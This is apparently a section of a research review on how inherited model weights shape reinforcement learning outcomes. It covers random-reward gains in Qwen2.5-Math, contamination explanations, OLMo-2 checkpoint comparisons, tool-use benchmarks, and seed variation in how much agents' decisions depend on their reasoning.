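These experiments show that the outcome is sensitive to the inherited weights, and that one property of those weights helps predict it. However, when Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened the other two.

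### Gains from random rewards

Inherited habits can matter so much that some models improve even when the reward is uninformative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
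|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned by coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin-flip reward worked far less well on Llama and OLMo models, which mostly failed to improve or got worse when trained with uninformative rewards. OLMo did improve clearly when it was rewarded for correct answers.

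Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, even though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with and without code, this shift would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain.

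The habit also helped without any training. When the researchers made every answer begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so a habit worth amplifying in one model can be harmful in another.

Random rewards push each answer up as often as down, so it is less obvious why they would amplify any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Once the probability has risen by, say, 20%, updates that would raise it further no longer count, but updates that lower it do. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so this downward bias doesn't affect it. Clipping also sets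 a lower limit, where it favours increases, and common tokens can reach that limit. Clipping therefore tends to favour what the model already does often. In runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell depending on the random seed.

### Competing explanations

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama but attributes it to contamination, meaning Qwen had probably seen the test problems before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the main evidence comes from two results. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that uninformative rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorised answers.

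*Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that the usual test may underestimate the untrained Qwen model because the standard chat format lowers its accuracy. Some of the apparent learning could therefore be the model adjusting to the format.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation, that more accurate models gain because fewer of their wrong answers earn a reward by chance. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

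All three explanations depend on a property inherited from the starting model, and the dispute is over whether that property is its habits, its memorised answers or its accuracy.

### Two checkpoints with identical training data

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the starting model more cleanly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used two checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-2. The first came from the end of its main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The second came 5 billion tokens later, early in a stage with more high-quality and task-focused text.

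Each checkpoint generated a set of answers to newly made arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned the rewards at random. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical rewards. They trained a small set of additional LoRA weights, which started from the same values in both checkpoints. They did 16 paired runs per set of answers, each with 500 updates.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
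|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Within each set, both checkpoints learned from the same data, so differences in the training answers or in the number of lucky wrong ones cannot explain this. Memorised test problems are also an unlikely cause, since the problems were synthetic.

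However, results vary widely between the runs behind these averages. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% accounts for nearly all of the average gain, and the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The comparison in the last two rows is more convincing because it does not depend on a single run.

Mao and colleagues also trained many OLMo-2 checkpoints in the ordinary way, with the agent generating new answers as it learned. An early checkpoint, taken after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, gained only 0.4 points on average even when correct answers earned the reward. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points with correct rewards but 4.3 with random ones. The checkpoint 5 billion tokens later gained 26.8 points with random rewards, because four of its eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

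That last result was not typical of later checkpoints. Across 12 of them, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. A little more pretraining can therefore change how a model responds to the same reinforcement learning.

Two checkpoints with the same score improved by very different amounts when researchers trained them by rewarding correct answers. Both initially solved 3.5% of the problems, but the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

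### New abilities or more frequent old ones

These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or mainly makes it use existing ones more often. Shao and colleagues favour the second view, at least for the amounts of training common in open-source research, and cite several earlier papers in support, including Yue and colleagues (2025). They also argue that rewards decided by a coin flip contain no information about mathematics, so a model that improves when trained on them must be drawing on something it already had.

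That argument applies only to uninformative rewards. When correct answers earned the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used more code at first and then less, while its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of real learning. Rewarding correct answers also had a clear advantage on a 2025 competition whose problems were newer than the models. The other rewards changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

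One way to test the two views is to give the starting model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task on 2.5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If training raises the success rate per attempt to 80%, the agent has become much more reliable at something the model could already do occasionally.

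An average score cannot show whether this happened. The OLMo-2 checkpoint whose score rose from 2.5% to about 82% with correct rewards might have started with a small chance of solving every problem, or it might have reliably solved one problem in 40 and had no chance on the rest. In the second case, allowing the starting checkpoint 100 attempts at each problem would hardly raise its score, and most of what the trained agent could do would be new. Mao and colleagues propose this kind of test for random-reward training as future work. They suggest that such training might help a model combine skills it already has, or might only teach it to choose its answers more reliably.

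Whether an ability counts as new also depends partly on the definition. An agent that learns to combine two familiar steps into a method it almost never used before has gained something useful, even if the starting model gave that method a tiny probability. The evidence so far indicates only that amplifying existing habits can explain large gains in some models, and that a model that lacks the basics gains little even from correct rewards. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer and a few hundred updates, so they don't establish a limit on what longer training could add.

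### What survives reinforcement learning

An advantage from the starting weights can persist even when every agent improves a lot during training. *MLToolBench* compared agents that began reinforcement learning directly from a general-purpose model with agents that first learned from demonstrations of tool use. Both then received the same 100 updates, with rewards for finishing the task and for individual tool calls. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a test set similar to the training tasks.

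| Model | Starting weights | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | General-purpose | 24.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | With demonstrations | 38.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | General-purpose | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | With demonstrations | 44.4 | 69.2 |

The advantage of the demonstrations shrank from 13.6 to 8.8 points in the smaller model and grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points in the larger one. Reinforcement learning therefore did not remove the difference between the starting points, although longer training might.

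Other inherited tendencies are easy to change. Before training, Mendi and Bent's agent stayed silent at 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, and spoke at 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. After one run in which they penalised missed opportunities more heavily than unnecessary remarks, these rates were 15.8% and 79.0%.

The agent's ability to tell when to speak and when to stay silent was harder to improve. The researchers measured this as the probability that the agent rates a moment for speaking above a moment for silence, so guessing would score 0.5. The starting model scored 0.637, and training with the two main rewards gave scores of 0.640 and 0.622. Reinforcement learning could therefore change how readily the agent spoke without making it better at judging when to speak.

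These are skills and habits, and values could behave differently. Maze agents kept preferences from an earlier goal when later training did not contradict them, but their goals were far simpler than those a language model could have. Researchers could test values in language models by adapting the pretraining experiment by Gandhi and colleagues. They would train copies of one model on texts that express different values, apply the same reinforcement learning to each, and compare their choices in situations that the rewards did not cover. Several runs per copy would show whether any remaining difference was larger than the variation between seeds.

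### Variation from one shared checkpoint

*MLToolBench* also measured how much agents vary when they start from the same weights. It trained the 35-billion-weight model with three seeds for each of two rewards, starting every run from the checkpoint trained on demonstrations.

| Reward | Tasks | Success in the three runs (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task outcome and tool calls | Similar to training | 69.2, 68.0, 68.8 | 0.6 |
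| Task outcome and tool calls | Less familiar | 48.0, 47.0, 49.0 | 1.0 |
| Task outcome only | Similar to training | 48.0, 46.8, 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Task outcome only | Less familiar | 44.0, 42.0, 43.0 | 1.0 |

These differences are small compared with the 10.4-point gap between the two starting points. Chance in the evaluation could also produce differences this large. Each figure for the familiar tasks comes from 250 attempts, and if every attempt had a 69% chance of success, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 2.9 points. But with only three runs, a measured standard deviation of 1.0 is compatible with a true value of up to about 6, assuming normally distributed scores.

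Agents with similar success rates may differ in how they reach their decisions. Mendi and Bent measured how much their agent's decision depended on the content of its written reasoning. They replaced all of the reasoning with neutral filler and counted how often the decision changed, then repeated the test but kept the first half. The *dependence gap* is the first rate minus the second, so it is positive when keeping the first half makes the decision change less often. In the starting model, the rates were 40.3% and 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

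They then ran reinforcement learning three times with each of two rewards, always from the same checkpoint. One reward was for correct decisions only, and the other added a bonus when cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision.

| Reward | Dependence gap in the three runs |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046, −0.070, +0.110 |
| Correct decisions plus the bonus | +0.080, +0.110, +0.063 |

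With the simpler reward, the gap changed sign in the second run, where keeping half of the reasoning changed more decisions than replacing all of it with filler. Each of the three gaps was statistically significant, so noise in the test is unlikely to explain the difference. A researcher who had trained only one agent could have concluded either that its reasoning helped preserve its decisions or that it did the opposite.

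The shared checkpoint cannot have caused these differences, because it was identical in every run. The training prompts, the sampled answers, rounding and the LoRA weights that Mendi and Bent added for reinforcement learning could all have contributed. LoRA usually sets one part of the new weights to random values and the other to zero. The agent then behaves exactly like the checkpoint at first, but the random part affects the direction of its first updates. If the seed also set these values, some of the variation could still come from random starting weights. Giving several runs the same initial LoRA weights but different samples would show how much of it does.

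A shared checkpoint can affect how much the results of its runs vary. In the paired runs by Mao and colleagues, results varied much more for the later checkpoint than for the earlier one. The starting weights could not explain why one run from the later checkpoint reached 80% when most did not, but they made such a result possible.
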